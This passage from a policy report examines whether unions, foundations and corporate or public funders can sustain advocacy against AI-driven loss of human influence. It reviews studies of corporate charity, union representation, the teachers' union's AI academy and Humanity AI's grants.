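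Bank of America's foundation, for instance, has good reason to give in New York, where many of the bank's employees live. But employees' location would not explain why giving to a district should rise when its representative joins a committee that matters to the bank.

A 1% increase in the number of a company's issues that a representative's committees covered was associated with about 0.04% more charitable giving in the district and 0.64% more in contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives money to candidates. Both kinds of giving also fell around the time a representative left Congress, then recovered as the replacement gained seniority.

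The researchers used these two figures to estimate how much corporate charity is political. They assumed that all PAC money is political, and that the political part of charity responds to committee seats as strongly as PAC money does. The rest of charity should not respond at all. This means that

political share × 0.637 = 0.040,

so the political share is about 6.3%. If committee seats affect the value of PAC money twice as much as the value of political charity, the share doubles to 12.6%.

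US companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3% of that is $1.13 billion, about 2.5 times what corporate PACs gave candidates in a year. Only about $5.5 billion of the total came from corporate foundations, and there is no public record of where most of the rest went. For foundations alone, 6.3% would be about $350 million.

This study gives stronger evidence of causation than the one on comments, because committee seats depend largely on seniority and on when other members leave, and a company's plans for its charity have little influence on either. But it doesn't show that legislators did anything in return or that any nonprofit changed its views. It also implies that most corporate charity does not depend on committee seats. The main lesson for would-be advocates is that a company's foundation can serve the company's political interests even when its grants look like ordinary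 charity.

### Public money and political activity

Government funding might discourage groups from speaking out, since few organizations want to offend a funder. Grant paperwork can also take up time that staff would otherwise spend on advocacy. And some groups misunderstand the law. In a 2000 survey, 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that organizations receiving government money were not allowed to lobby.

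But public money also gives a group something to lobby for. A government that relies on a nonprofit to run its shelters or clinics may find it hard to punish it for speaking out. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, tested which of these pressures was stronger.

They first used a 1998 national survey of 1,236 religious congregations, about 3% of which received public money for social services. Of the congregations with public money, 59% had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, compared with 41% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, religious tradition, community involvement and other differences, congregations with public money were still more likely to engage in each of the eight activities, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Their odds of organizing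 or joining a demonstration were about three and a half times as high.

The congregations survey covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether the money or the activity came first. Chaves and colleagues therefore used a second dataset, which followed nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1994. They ran 12 tests of whether public funding predicted later lobbying, controlling for earlier lobbying where they had the data. Three tests showed a significant increase and nine showed no clear effect. They also tested whether lobbying brought in public money, and 5 of 24 tests supported this.

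The most serious weakness is that the researchers didn't know what the groups were lobbying for. A shelter that asks for a larger shelter budget counts the same as one that attacks the mayor's housing policy. Chaves and colleagues reply that the results were similar for demonstrations, which seem less likely to be about an organization's own budget. They also argue that a larger shelter budget helps homeless people as well as the shelter.

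The study also left out groups whose main purpose is advocacy. Chaves and colleagues suspect that public money would not suppress those groups either. They may be wrong, because a group that only campaigns has much less to bargain with than a shelter, which provides a service the government needs. An organization that represented people against AI-driven disempowerment might be closer to a campaign group, unless it also did something useful for the government, such as retraining workers.

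Later research mostly supports the original finding. *Fear the Government?* (2016) combined 218 estimates from 38 studies and found a slight positive relationship between government funding and advocacy. Combining studies makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias they share. If politically active groups are better at winning grants, for example, that could bias many of the 38 studies in the same way.

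Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, came closer to measuring how groups advocate. They sorted 19 kinds of policy engagement into three types, one of them adversarial. Groups that got a larger share of their funding from government did more of all three. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that public money generally makes nonprofits docile.

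*Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?* used the European Union's register of lobbyists and found, in contrast to the American results, that groups with a larger share of government funding spent substantially less on lobbying. The conflict may be smaller than it seems. Spending is a different measure from activity, and a group with good official contacts might need to spend less. Groups may also be unable to use some grants for lobbying and have little other money for it. Still, the result is a warning for any group that expects to rely almost entirely on government funding. Few of the congregations in the American study came close to that, since only seven got more than 10% of their income from government.

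### Unions and unequal representation

Members fund their unions, so studies of unions are evidence on whether member-funded organizations make politicians listen to people who are not rich. Becher and Stegmueller (2021), in *Reducing Unequal Representation*, combined the opinions of 223,000 survey respondents with votes in the US House of Representatives and records of union membership in each district. They measured how closely representatives' votes followed the opinions of their poorer and richer constituents.

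Representatives were about six to eight percentage points more responsive to the poor where union membership was one standard deviation higher. They responded about equally to rich and poor in districts with relatively strong unions, but tended to favor the rich elsewhere.

Districts with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this could be a coincidence of local politics. Becher and Stegmueller controlled for economic and institutional differences. They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect how representatives vote only through its effect on union membership. They based it on history and geography, so the approach would fail if the same history had shaped local politics in another way, such as by leaving behind a strong party organization. Their evidence for a causal effect is therefore better than a simple correlation, but not conclusive.

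*Labor Union Strength and the Equality of Political Representation* (Flavin 2018) had already found a similar pattern among US states. States with more union members gave citizens' opinions more equal weight, but union campaign contributions did not make representation more equal. If Flavin is right that members matter more than contributions, a union that lost its members to automation might not recover its influence by finding a rich donor.

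### Whom interest groups speak for

Even a well-funded group may not want what the public wants. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the federal government adopted each change within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th income percentile (their proxy for the economic elite), and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

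In a model that included all three, support from the elite and from interest groups predicted whether a policy was adopted, while support from middle-income people made almost no difference. Interest groups did not make up for this by taking the public's side. The positions of mass-membership groups correlated only weakly with middle-income opinion (0.12), and for business groups the correlation was slightly negative.

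Published criticism has mostly concerned the comparison of the rich with the middle class, whose opinions are so similar that a statistical model has trouble separating them. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the model tended to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

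These criticisms cast serious doubt on the claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence, but much less on the finding that interest groups' positions predict policy. Groups may, however, partly choose positions they expect to win. For potential sponsors, the most useful result is probably that mass-membership groups' positions are only weakly linked to public opinion, so a large membership does not ensure that a group will press for what most people want.

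For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organizations that represented women, racial minorities or low-income people, and interviewed officials at 40 of them. The organizations were considerably more active on issues that affected their better-off members than on those that affected their worse-off members. Women's groups, for example, gave welfare policy less attention than its importance to poor women would suggest.

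Her survey relied on what organizations reported about themselves, and she did not design it to measure the effect of donors. Members, staff and allies could all have pushed groups toward the same priorities. But an organization that claimed to speak for everyone losing influence to AI could easily have the same problem. It might put most of its effort into protecting lawyers and programmers, who have money and connections, and much less into call center workers.

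### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies examined advocacy about AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. They agree only that outside money does not generally stop groups from speaking out. Nonprofits commented more after corporate gifts, and most research on public grants found that political activity stayed the same or rose slightly.

The risk is more in what groups advocate for than in how much they advocate. The study of regulatory comments measured whether grantees' comments resembled their funder's, whereas most of the studies of government funding counted activity regardless of its purpose. Corporate money may therefore look worse partly because researchers applied a stricter test to it. A grant from either source could lead a group to speak more often while avoiding subjects its funder dislikes.

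The studies also mostly leave out groups that never found a patron. Bertrand and colleagues included only nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and commented on a rule, and the other surveys of organizations could reach only those that existed. If AI owners refused to fund a campaign to tax automation, and the campaign never began, it would not appear in these data. The studies therefore can't show whether patrons avoid advocacy that threatens their wealth.

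Some details suggest that corporate influence could be stronger in AI than the averages imply. In the study of comments, the link between gifts and comments was stronger for rules that attracted a lot of attention and in industries where a few companies earned most of the revenue. Both conditions apply to the leading AI developers. But gifts seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy nonprofits commented, and many AI advocacy groups are nonprofits of this kind. That result was marginally significant at best, so it offers only slight reassurance.

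Researchers could repeat the comment study for AI if they knew who funded each group and when. Corporate foundations have to publish their grants, but Bertrand and colleagues could not see companies' direct gifts or executives' large personal gifts. A study of AI patrons would likewise miss gifts made through limited liability companies.

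## Labor unions: the record of bargaining, lobbying and deals with AI companies

Labor unions are the only one of the five candidates that large numbers of ordinary people already pay for. Most of their money comes from dues, which employers often deduct from members' wages and pass on to the union. The Writers Guild of America West charges screenwriters 1.5% of their earnings plus a small fixed fee, and the United Auto Workers (UAW) charges most members two and a half hours' pay a month, or about 1.4%. Members also elect their leaders and vote on contracts, which gives a union a better claim to speak for people than a foundation or a company. Unions may also lobby without limit.

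According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026), 14.7 million American workers belonged to unions in 2025. Full-time members had median earnings of $1,404 a week, or about $73,000 a year. If all 14.7 million earned that much and paid 1.5% of it in dues, unions would collect about $1,100 per member, or $16 billion a year. The true total is probably lower, since some members work part time and some unions charge less. Even 1% of $16 billion would be $160 million a year for advocacy on AI.

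Union members made up 10.0% of US wage and salary workers in 2025, down from 20.1% in 1983. The share is a little over a fifth in Britain and more than two-thirds in Sweden. American unions are also weakest where AI may displace people first. Membership is 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services, which are full of desk work that AI now does well. In government, membership is 32.9%, and government workers make up about half of all union members. Unions' income may therefore hold up for a while, but many of the first people to lose their jobs to AI will have no union to represent them.

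Free riding is a problem for unions too. Their contracts cover 1.8 million workers who report no union membership. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, no American public employee has had to pay a union, and about half the states forbid private-sector contracts that require workers to pay. Nearly a third of government workers still belong to a union voluntarily, although Olson thought compulsion was essential to large unions. Help with grievances, loyalty and pressure from colleagues evidently persuade many people to pay.

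### The union that paid for Earth Day

Unions have sometimes paid for causes much wider than their members' wages. The United Auto Workers was the largest financial backer of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, when about 20 million Americans took part in environmental rallies and lessons. Denis Hayes, who coordinated the event, later said it would probably have flopped without the union. Cleaner air benefits everyone, so this was close to the kind of sponsorship people facing AI-driven disempowerment would need.

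The union's enthusiasm faded when environmental rules seemed to threaten car jobs. After the 1973 oil shock and heavy layoffs, the UAW joined the car companies in asking Congress to delay and loosen exhaust standards, which Congress did in 1977. In 1990 the union lobbied against a bill that would have raised fuel economy standards by about 40%. Two decades later, it supported the Obama administration's much tougher standards. These set targets by vehicle size, so they put less pressure on companies to drop the larger vehicles that many UAW members built. Evidently, the design of a reform can determine whether a union funds it or lobbies against it.

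AI should cause less of this conflict for most unions than pollution did, because limiting automation protects both their members' jobs and everyone else's influence. The UAW's current president, Shawn Fain, said that "human beings have to come first", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Unions whose members build data centers are the most like the autoworkers of 1977.

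### What strikes and contracts have won

The best-known contract terms on AI came from the 2023 Hollywood strikes, which lasted 148 days for the Writers Guild of America and 118 days for the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI-generated text as source material, because doing so could have reduced a writer's credit and pay. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. The actors' contract required studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them. If a studio made the replica during a job and used it for extra scenes, it generally owed the performer for the days they would have worked on those scenes. A studio that wanted to use a wholly synthetic character in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over it.

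These terms protected writers and actors without stopping studios from using AI. They applied only to the companies that signed, and only for about three years before the contracts were open to renegotiation. Writers approved their contract almost unanimously, but 22% of the actors who voted rejected theirs, and the AI terms were a common complaint. The strikes succeeded largely because studios could not make films without writers and actors, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that kind of leverage.

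Other unions have since bargained over automation and AI. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and threatened to strike again in January 2025, before their employers agreed to a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported in May that the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently added language on AI to its contract. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year.

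Hyundai Motor's South Korean union told the company in January 2026 that no humanoid robot could enter a plant without an agreement between labor and management. But Hyundai planned to use the robots first at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the workers have no union. A strong union may therefore influence only where automation begins, unless workers elsewhere organize or the law protects them.

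### The AFL-CIO's campaign

Unions can lobby for laws that cover employers no union bargains with. Most large American unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions that by its own count represents nearly 15 million workers. In October 2025 it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, with a set of principles and a national education and mobilization program.

The eight principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly concern work. The AFL-CIO wants employers to negotiate with workers before introducing AI and to give notice before cutting jobs. It wants workers to be able to appeal automated decisions about pay, discipline or firing to a human, and to override AI when their professional judgment differs. It also wants unions to have a place in taxpayer-funded AI research. The last principle is about civil rights and democracy, including the use of AI to produce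 misinformation.

In March 2026 the AFL-CIO held a summit for workers, lawmakers, academics, nonprofit leaders and corporate representatives. Its president, Liz Shuler, told them she wanted "unconventional partnerships", according to *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026). AI was the main topic for much of the federation's convention in June. Delegates committed the federation in *Resolution 7* (2026) to a broad campaign for worker-centered AI laws in every state, a stronger safety net and a duty on employers to bargain over new technology.

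In one part of the resolution, delegates sought to stop governments from using AI to make decisions about people's rights or as an excuse to eliminate public jobs. This bears directly on disempowerment because human officials can refuse orders, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the reasons that states answer to their citizens. The unions want this partly to protect their members' jobs, but everyone would benefit.

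Delegates also resolved to look for partners in philanthropy and business. The AFL-CIO already has a partnership with Microsoft, agreed in December 2023. *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026) reports that they now work together on training and on policies for responsible AI. As part of the deal, Microsoft also promised to stay neutral when AFL-CIO unions try to organize its workers (*American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, 2025). That promise is valuable to unions because new members pay dues, so the federation has something to lose if it falls out with Microsoft.

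Unions' legislative record on AI is mixed so far. In July 2025, after the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the AFL-CIO set up a task force to help unions promote state laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* described three early efforts. Oregon had passed a bill, supported by its nurses' association, barring AI systems from using the title "nurse". In Massachusetts, the Teamsters supported a bill requiring a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. California's labor federation wanted to stop employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or fire people.

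California's legislature passed that last bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it was too broad. In 2023 and 2024, he had vetoed bills the Teamsters wanted that would have required human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. But he signed a 2024 law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, that protects performers from vague contracts for digital replicas. Unions seem to do better with rules for a single occupation than with rules that restrict employers in general, though these are too few bills to establish a pattern. Newsom later issued an executive order on AI, which the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO dismissed as "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

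Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology industry group, argued in a statement to The Washington Post that limiting AI's productivity would slow the growth of wages and the economy. He wants unions to press Congress for better programs for displaced workers instead. That trade might be good for workers' incomes, but it would leave people dependent on public payments and without the bargaining power of their work, which is the milder form of gradual disempowerment.

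### Data centers divide the unions

The building trades have gained more from AI than any other part of the labor movement. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reported that data centers supply at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in the Columbus, Ohio, area, and at least half of those worked by members of a local electricians' union in the Washington, D.C., area. A boilermakers' union in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200, because data centers need new power plants. Google has given $10 million to a union-backed program that trains electricians.

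Some of these unions' income depends on AI, which bears on the shared-interest argument. If a moratorium stopped all data-center work in Columbus and the members found no other work, they would lose about 40% of their wages, and their unions would lose about 40% of their dues. Other construction would replace some of that income, but few union leaders would willingly take the risk.

Building unions opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers in Maine, which the governor vetoed. They also opposed standards proposed in Illinois and an attempt to end a tax exemption for data centers in Virginia. At local meetings, union members are sometimes the only people who speak in favor of a project. Katie Muth, a state senator in Pennsylvania, told Levy that she struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for regulating data centers because unions were backing a weaker bill.

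Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, replied to critics that if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". He has a point, since only about a third of commercial construction uses union labor. A union that refused the work would lose dues and might not delay construction at all. But this is a much better reason for taking the jobs than for lobbying against regulation, where unions do seem to affect the outcome.

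In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data-center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. National Nurses United endorsed the proposal. The electrical workers' union urged its members, who number about 900,000, to lobby against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). In June the flight attendants' union wanted a slowdown but had not formally endorsed the bill. By August, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed the union among the bill's supporters. At the August convention of AFSCME, a public employees' union, some locals and a retirees' chapter proposed that AFSCME consider supporting state and local moratoriums.

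The AFL-CIO's convention settled on a compromise in June, resolving that data centers should employ union labor and that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that this did not go far enough. The demands would make data centers more expensive but do little to limit what companies do with AI once the centers are running.

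The balance could shift further toward the building trades. In a formal count of AFL-CIO delegates, a union's votes depend on its membership. Suppose an office workers' union and a construction union each have a million members. If automation removes 30% of the office workers while data centers enlarge the construction union by 20%, the construction union's share of their combined votes rises from 50% to 63%. The office workers, who have the most reason to want limits on AI, would lose influence inside the labor movement as well as outside it. But the construction boom may not last, and builders would have less reason to defend data centers if they had no more to build.

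### The teachers' academy

The clearest case of AI companies paying a union is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, announced in July 2025. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten nationwide, over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000.

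OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) describes the company's contribution as $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering help, computing and advice. Teachers and course developers would also get priority access to OpenAI's technology and credits to build their own tools with it.

The $23 million total is small for a union with 1.8 million members. It comes to $4.6 million a year, or about $2.60 per member, which the AFT could replace with a very small increase in dues. The companies therefore could not do the whole union much harm by withdrawing, though the academy depends on them far more. For the companies, $23 million spread over 400,000 teachers is less than $60 each, a low price for access to people who influence what schools buy.

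Critics think the arrangement compromises the union. A blog post, *An Uncomfortable Union*, argues that the companies ultimately want to replace teachers, which makes them strange partners for an organization that exists to protect teachers. Weingarten has replied that the union approached the companies and that they have "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She conceded to Sparks that the companies had been slower to accept the academy's standards for safety and privacy, because this would mean changing their products.

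Company funding for the academy has not kept the AFT from seeking restrictions and taxes on the industry. In May 2026, less than a year after the academy's launch, Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. She also called for a tax on large technology companies. In July the union adopted a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that would apply such a tax to AI profits, large-scale automation and data centers, which could cost all three of the academy's funders money. In September she described warnings that AI could extinguish humanity as "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

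This is good evidence that corporate money did not silence the union, though we can't tell from it what the AFT would have done without the money. The union has not supported the data-center moratorium, for example, but Weingarten said it was deferring to the AFL-CIO, where the building trades are a more obvious influence than the academy's funders. The AFT's position on training is harder to defend. Weingarten's plan called for the federal government to develop teacher training independently of AI developers. The July resolution supported research free of industry funding, but also promised to promote an academy that AI developers pay for.

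The relationship has also led to agreements with two of the funders, Microsoft and Anthropic. In September 2026 the union and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, which the union described as legally enforceable (AFT, 2026). Two months later the union announced a binding agreement with Anthropic that the union said would apply in thousands of schools (AFT, 2026). The advocacy group Fairplay praised the Microsoft deal but thought Congress and the states should have acted first, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026).

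The most detailed criticism comes from the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but it acknowledges that the agreement stops Microsoft from training AI on student and teacher data. It objects that the definitions exclude general products that schools use every day, such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot. It adds that school districts get the protections only if they ask, that the agreement expires after two years, and that the party on the schools' side is the academy that Microsoft funds. If this is right, any enforcement dispute would set the academy against its largest donor. The agreements may still protect children better than no rules would, but they are a poor substitute for a law, which the companies could not decline to renew.

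### What automation would do to dues

Unions face a more basic problem than corporate gifts, because their income depends on their members' wages. Suppose a union has 100,000 members who each earn the median of $73,000 a year and pay dues of 1.5%. It spends $95 million a year on negotiating contracts, helping members and running its offices, and the rest on politics. Then automation removes 30% of its members' wages. Suppose these costs fall by only 20% as membership shrinks, because offices and staff are hard to cut quickly.

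| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Members' total wages | $7.30 billion | $5.11 billion |
| Dues at 1.5% | $109.5 million | $76.7 million |
| Bargaining, services and offices | $95.0 million | $76.0 million |
| Left for politics | $14.5 million | $0.7 million |

Income falls by 30%, but the money left for politics falls by about 95%. If the losses all come from layoffs, 30,000 people need retraining, benefits and someone to argue for them at the same time. The spending figures are invented. A union could protect its political budget by cutting services, but members who got less for their dues might leave.

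The union could instead raise dues, but to collect as much as before from 70% of the wages, it would have to raise the rate from 1.5% to about 2.1%. Each remaining member would pay roughly $470 more a year while many feared for their own jobs. This dependence on dues is the main weakness of by-product lobbying.

A union that saved money now, while its members still had jobs, could keep lobbying for years after its dues began to fall. The UAW, for example, had more than $800 million in its strike fund when it struck the three big Detroit carmakers in 2023. But if a union invested its savings in a broad stock fund, some of that money would be in AI companies.

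New members would help too. At their June convention, AFL-CIO delegates committed the federation to gaining at least 2 million members by 2032, according to the North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. That growth of about 13% would make up for less than half of a 30% loss. It would also reverse a long decline in American union membership, which has fallen by 3 million since 1983.

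### Organizing people without jobs

Unions can keep some members who lose their jobs. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, unions have long been closely linked to the funds that pay unemployment insurance. Many workers join the union along with the fund, and have a reason to keep paying when they are out of work. Olson thought the unemployed lacked this kind of selective incentive, and it probably helps explain why union membership in those countries is so high. But governments subsidize the insurance and set its rules, so a hostile government can weaken the incentive.

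Retired people also join unions in large numbers. They make up about half the members of Italy's largest union confederation, the CGIL, and many have their dues deducted from their public pensions. Unions could collect dues the same way from people who lived on a public dividend from AI profits. Someone who received $12,000 a year and paid 1.5% would contribute $180, about a sixth of what a typical full-time American union member would pay at that rate. Whoever paid the dividend would have to agree to deduct the dues, though, and could threaten to stop.

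In 2011 the British union Unite opened community membership to people without jobs, initially for 50 pence a week, or £26 a year. A million members at that price would bring in £26 million a year, which could pay for a substantial campaign but not much individual help. Without that help, fewer people might join.

Even a well-funded union of people outside employment would have no labor to withhold in a strike. Its power would come from votes, lawsuits and publicity, and in many ways it would be more like the American association of retired people that Walker studied than a traditional union. Existing unions could still give it a strong start because they have staff, legal expertise, relationships with legislators and, for now, members whose work employers need. For instance, they could bargain for contracts that require employers to prepay several years of union membership for anyone they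 replace with AI. The displaced workers would then keep their representation without paying for it themselves, but only at companies where a union was strong enough to win such a term before the layoffs began.

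## Independent foundations: the record of their grants and their grantees

Foundations get their money from investments and donations, so they could keep paying for advocacy after displaced workers had stopped paying union dues. A foundation counts as independent here if no AI developer controls it, though it may own shares in AI companies.

Some independent foundations spend old endowments, such as the Ford Foundation's $16 billion, which grew out of a car fortune. Others spend newer technology fortunes, whose owners are often still alive and investing. Old endowments can hold AI shares too, but their trustees are less likely to have founded a technology company or to have friends who run one.

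A foundation that is independent of AI companies may still not fund what a movement wants. Historians have debated this in detail in the case of a small American fund that was clearly not trying to protect its wealth.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In 1920, Harvard student Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he blamed private property for people's unhappiness, as Witt (2022) recounts in *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it to people who would use it for social change. The resulting foundation, usually called the Garland Fund, opened in 1922. Garland told its board not to try to control the policy of any group it funded.

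The Garland Fund gave the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) $2,500, and later another $865.50, to publicize a federal anti-lynching bill. The NAACP was then working mainly against lynching and mob violence, and no foundation had supported it before.

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Fund later used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from fighting racial violence to education. She calls this "movement capture". To measure the NAACP's priorities, she read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often four subjects came up. Racial violence got the most attention every year until 1931, after which education took up much more of the board's time.

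Shortly before this, the Fund had changed how it chose projects. In May 1929 its treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that its grants lacked a clear purpose, and the board stopped accepting applications and decided that its members would design and sponsor projects themselves. A committee of three, which included the NAACP's James Weldon Johnson, proposed a civil rights campaign costing about $300,000, of which only $10,000 was for work on lynching. In 1924 Johnson had advised the Fund to put anti-lynching work first, and had listed school funding last.

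Francis also relies on letters from 1930, when Morris Ernst was pressing Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White replied that he, Johnson and a colleague were unsure what Ernst wanted. White eventually sent Ernst a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and said he had "no pride of authorship". The final plan asked for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and the Fund's board approved it six to five. The campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

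The main dissenter has been the legal historian John Fabian Witt, who argued in a published exchange with Francis that NAACP leaders had also steered the Fund's money toward what they already wanted. Dan Ernst summarized the exchange in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020). Witt's argument has some support, since Johnson sat on both the Fund's board and the committee that wrote the plan.

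*The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) quotes Johnson and White arguing that Black Americans did "not dare organize today" and that money alone could do little about it. They wanted a campaign that would make bolder action possible. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) similarly describes the lawsuits as a way to make labor organizing possible, partly by giving Black workers legal protection from violence. If that is right, the new plan kept more of the old agenda than Francis suggests.

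Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, is no longer interested in who captured whom and prefers to describe a "mutual remaking", in which civil rights and labor groups changed one another through their dealings with the Fund. He also points out that Baldwin, the Fund's most influential director, opposed the grant, as did its Communist members. The Fund was therefore divided over the plan. But Francis's argument requires only that the NAACP had to accept the terms of whichever directors could get a grant approved, whether or not the others agreed.

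Part of the change came from a shortage of money rather than anyone's preferences. The Fund's investments had almost doubled in the 1920s, but then the stock market crashed. The NAACP received barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000, and its lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this could pay for only one national campaign and chose education. Lynching had already disappeared from the plan by then, so the crash explains the focus on schools better than it explains the neglect of violence. The NAACP still campaigned for another federal anti-lynching bill in the mid-1930s.

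Several prominent scholars have accepted Francis's account. She makes a good case that the Fund influenced the NAACP's priorities, but it is much less certain that the NAACP would have centered its legal work on racial violence without that influence.

The case matters for AI because the Fund's directors had no financial reason to prefer schools, so the shared-interest argument cannot explain their choice. A foundation that owns no AI shares could still turn a group that wanted to stop layoffs into one that taught people to use chatbots, simply because its board thought that more worthwhile. Board seats for the people concerned might help, but Johnson had one, and the Fund still took three of the five places on the joint committee it set up with the NAACP to oversee the grant.

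### Humanity AI's $500 million

Humanity AI is the largest effort by independent foundations to give the public more say over AI. Ten American foundations announced it in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described the aim as weakening developers' control over the technology. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

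Most of the members' money came from outside AI. The endowments of Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and Doris Duke came from cars, insurance, banking, electronics and tobacco, respectively, and Lumina's came from student loans. The Omidyar Network's money came from eBay, the Kapor Foundation's from 1980s software, and the Siegel Family Endowment's from a hedge fund. The Mozilla Foundation is harder to classify because it owns the maker of the Firefox browser, a company that has long earned most of its revenue from Google's payments to be Firefox's default search engine.

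The commitment averages $100 million a year, or $10 million per foundation. Members give most of it through their own grants rather than a common fund, and each has agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security). A foundation that had long funded education could presumably meet much of its commitment by funding education projects that involve AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the $500 million is new support for advocacy.

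Grants from the common fund are easier to trace. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in grants from it, including $10 million for a later open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows where the other $8 million went. Ten organizations got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a new program run by the research institute Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America. Counting both partners, there were 12 recipients.

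Some other accounts don't add up, probably because their lists are incomplete. For instance, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) omits one of the ten, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, so its list comes to $7.5 million.

Neither foundation says how much of the money is for organizing or lobbying, but Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* sorts seven of the recipients by the kind of work they do. The first three rows below follow its groupings, and the others follow Ford's descriptions.

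| Main kind of work | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity | $1.5 million |
| Grassroots knowledge and research | Distributed AI Research Institute, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $1.0 million |
| Journalism and work with industry | Pulitzer Center, Partnership on AI | $1.0 million |
| Policy ideas, guidance for colleges, art | Council on Foreign Relations, Student Defense, Kinfolk Tech | $1.5 million |
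| Public education and community discussion | AI Civics | $3.0 million |

On this count, policy advocates got about 19% of the first $8 million. The true share could be higher, since a charity can spend unrestricted money on lobbying within the legal limits, or lower, since the three advocacy groups also do a lot of research. AI Civics alone got twice as much as those three groups combined. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, got $500,000. Only the description of the Center for Democracy and Technology's grant mentions legislation, and no grant description mentions recruiting members or organizing workers.

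The tax on private foundations' lobbying probably explains some of this pattern. David Pozen, a law professor, has suggested that tax rules since 1969 also push foundations toward lawsuits. Witt doubts that this changes what movements do. He argues that if a campaign works best with a certain mix of lawsuits and organizing, a movement that saves money on lawsuits will spend the savings on both. But he concedes that tax rules can strengthen one faction when a movement disagrees about strategy. Opponents of AI-driven disempowerment disagree a great deal about strategy, so a foundation's lawyers could influence which of them grow.

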